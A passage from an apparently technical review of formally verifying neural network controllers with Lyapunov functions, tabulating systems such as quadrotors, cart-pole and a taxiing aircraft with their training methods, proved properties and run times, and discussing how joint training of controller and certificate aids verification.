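| Planar quadrotor, discrete time | 6 | Joint training | Convergence to the goal | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with distance sensor, discrete time | 8, including estimation errors | Joint training | Convergence to the goal | 8.9 hours |
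| Cart and pole, continuous time | 4 | Joint training | Arrival and permanence in a small set | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor, continuous time | 6 | Joint training | Invariance only | 58 hours |
| Oscillating masses, discrete time | 4 to 8 | Imitation of MPC | Convergence to a neighborhood | 13 seconds to 35 minutes |
| Taxiing aircraft, discrete time | 2 | Models from earlier work, partly modified | Convergence to either of two points | 44 hours to list the regions |

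The computers, networks and regions differ, so the times indicate only rough scale. The masses have linear dynamics and a known controller, which explains much of their advantage. For the quadrotor in continuous time, the researchers proved invariance with the thin-band check described earlier, but could not prove that trajectories move inward from farther out. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, they only simulated trajectories.

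An experiment in the same work suggests how much joint training can help. After an initial stage of training, all sampled trajectories of the cart and pole converged to the goal, but formal verification never succeeded. It always succeeded after a further stage trained both the controller and the Lyapunov function on counterexamples. An engineer who had to keep the controller from the initial stage could have adjusted only the Lyapunov function, and the experiment does not test whether that would have been enough.

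Very little of the published evidence concerns neural policies that were fully trained before the proof began. Song, Wang and Yang proved invariance for 45 such policies, and Lechner and colleagues proved arrival for two, but the researchers had trained all of these policies themselves. Long and colleagues and Mandal and colleagues gave formal proofs for jointly trained policies. The taxiing aircraft is the closest match to a supplied policy that settles away from its goal, but it has only two state variables.
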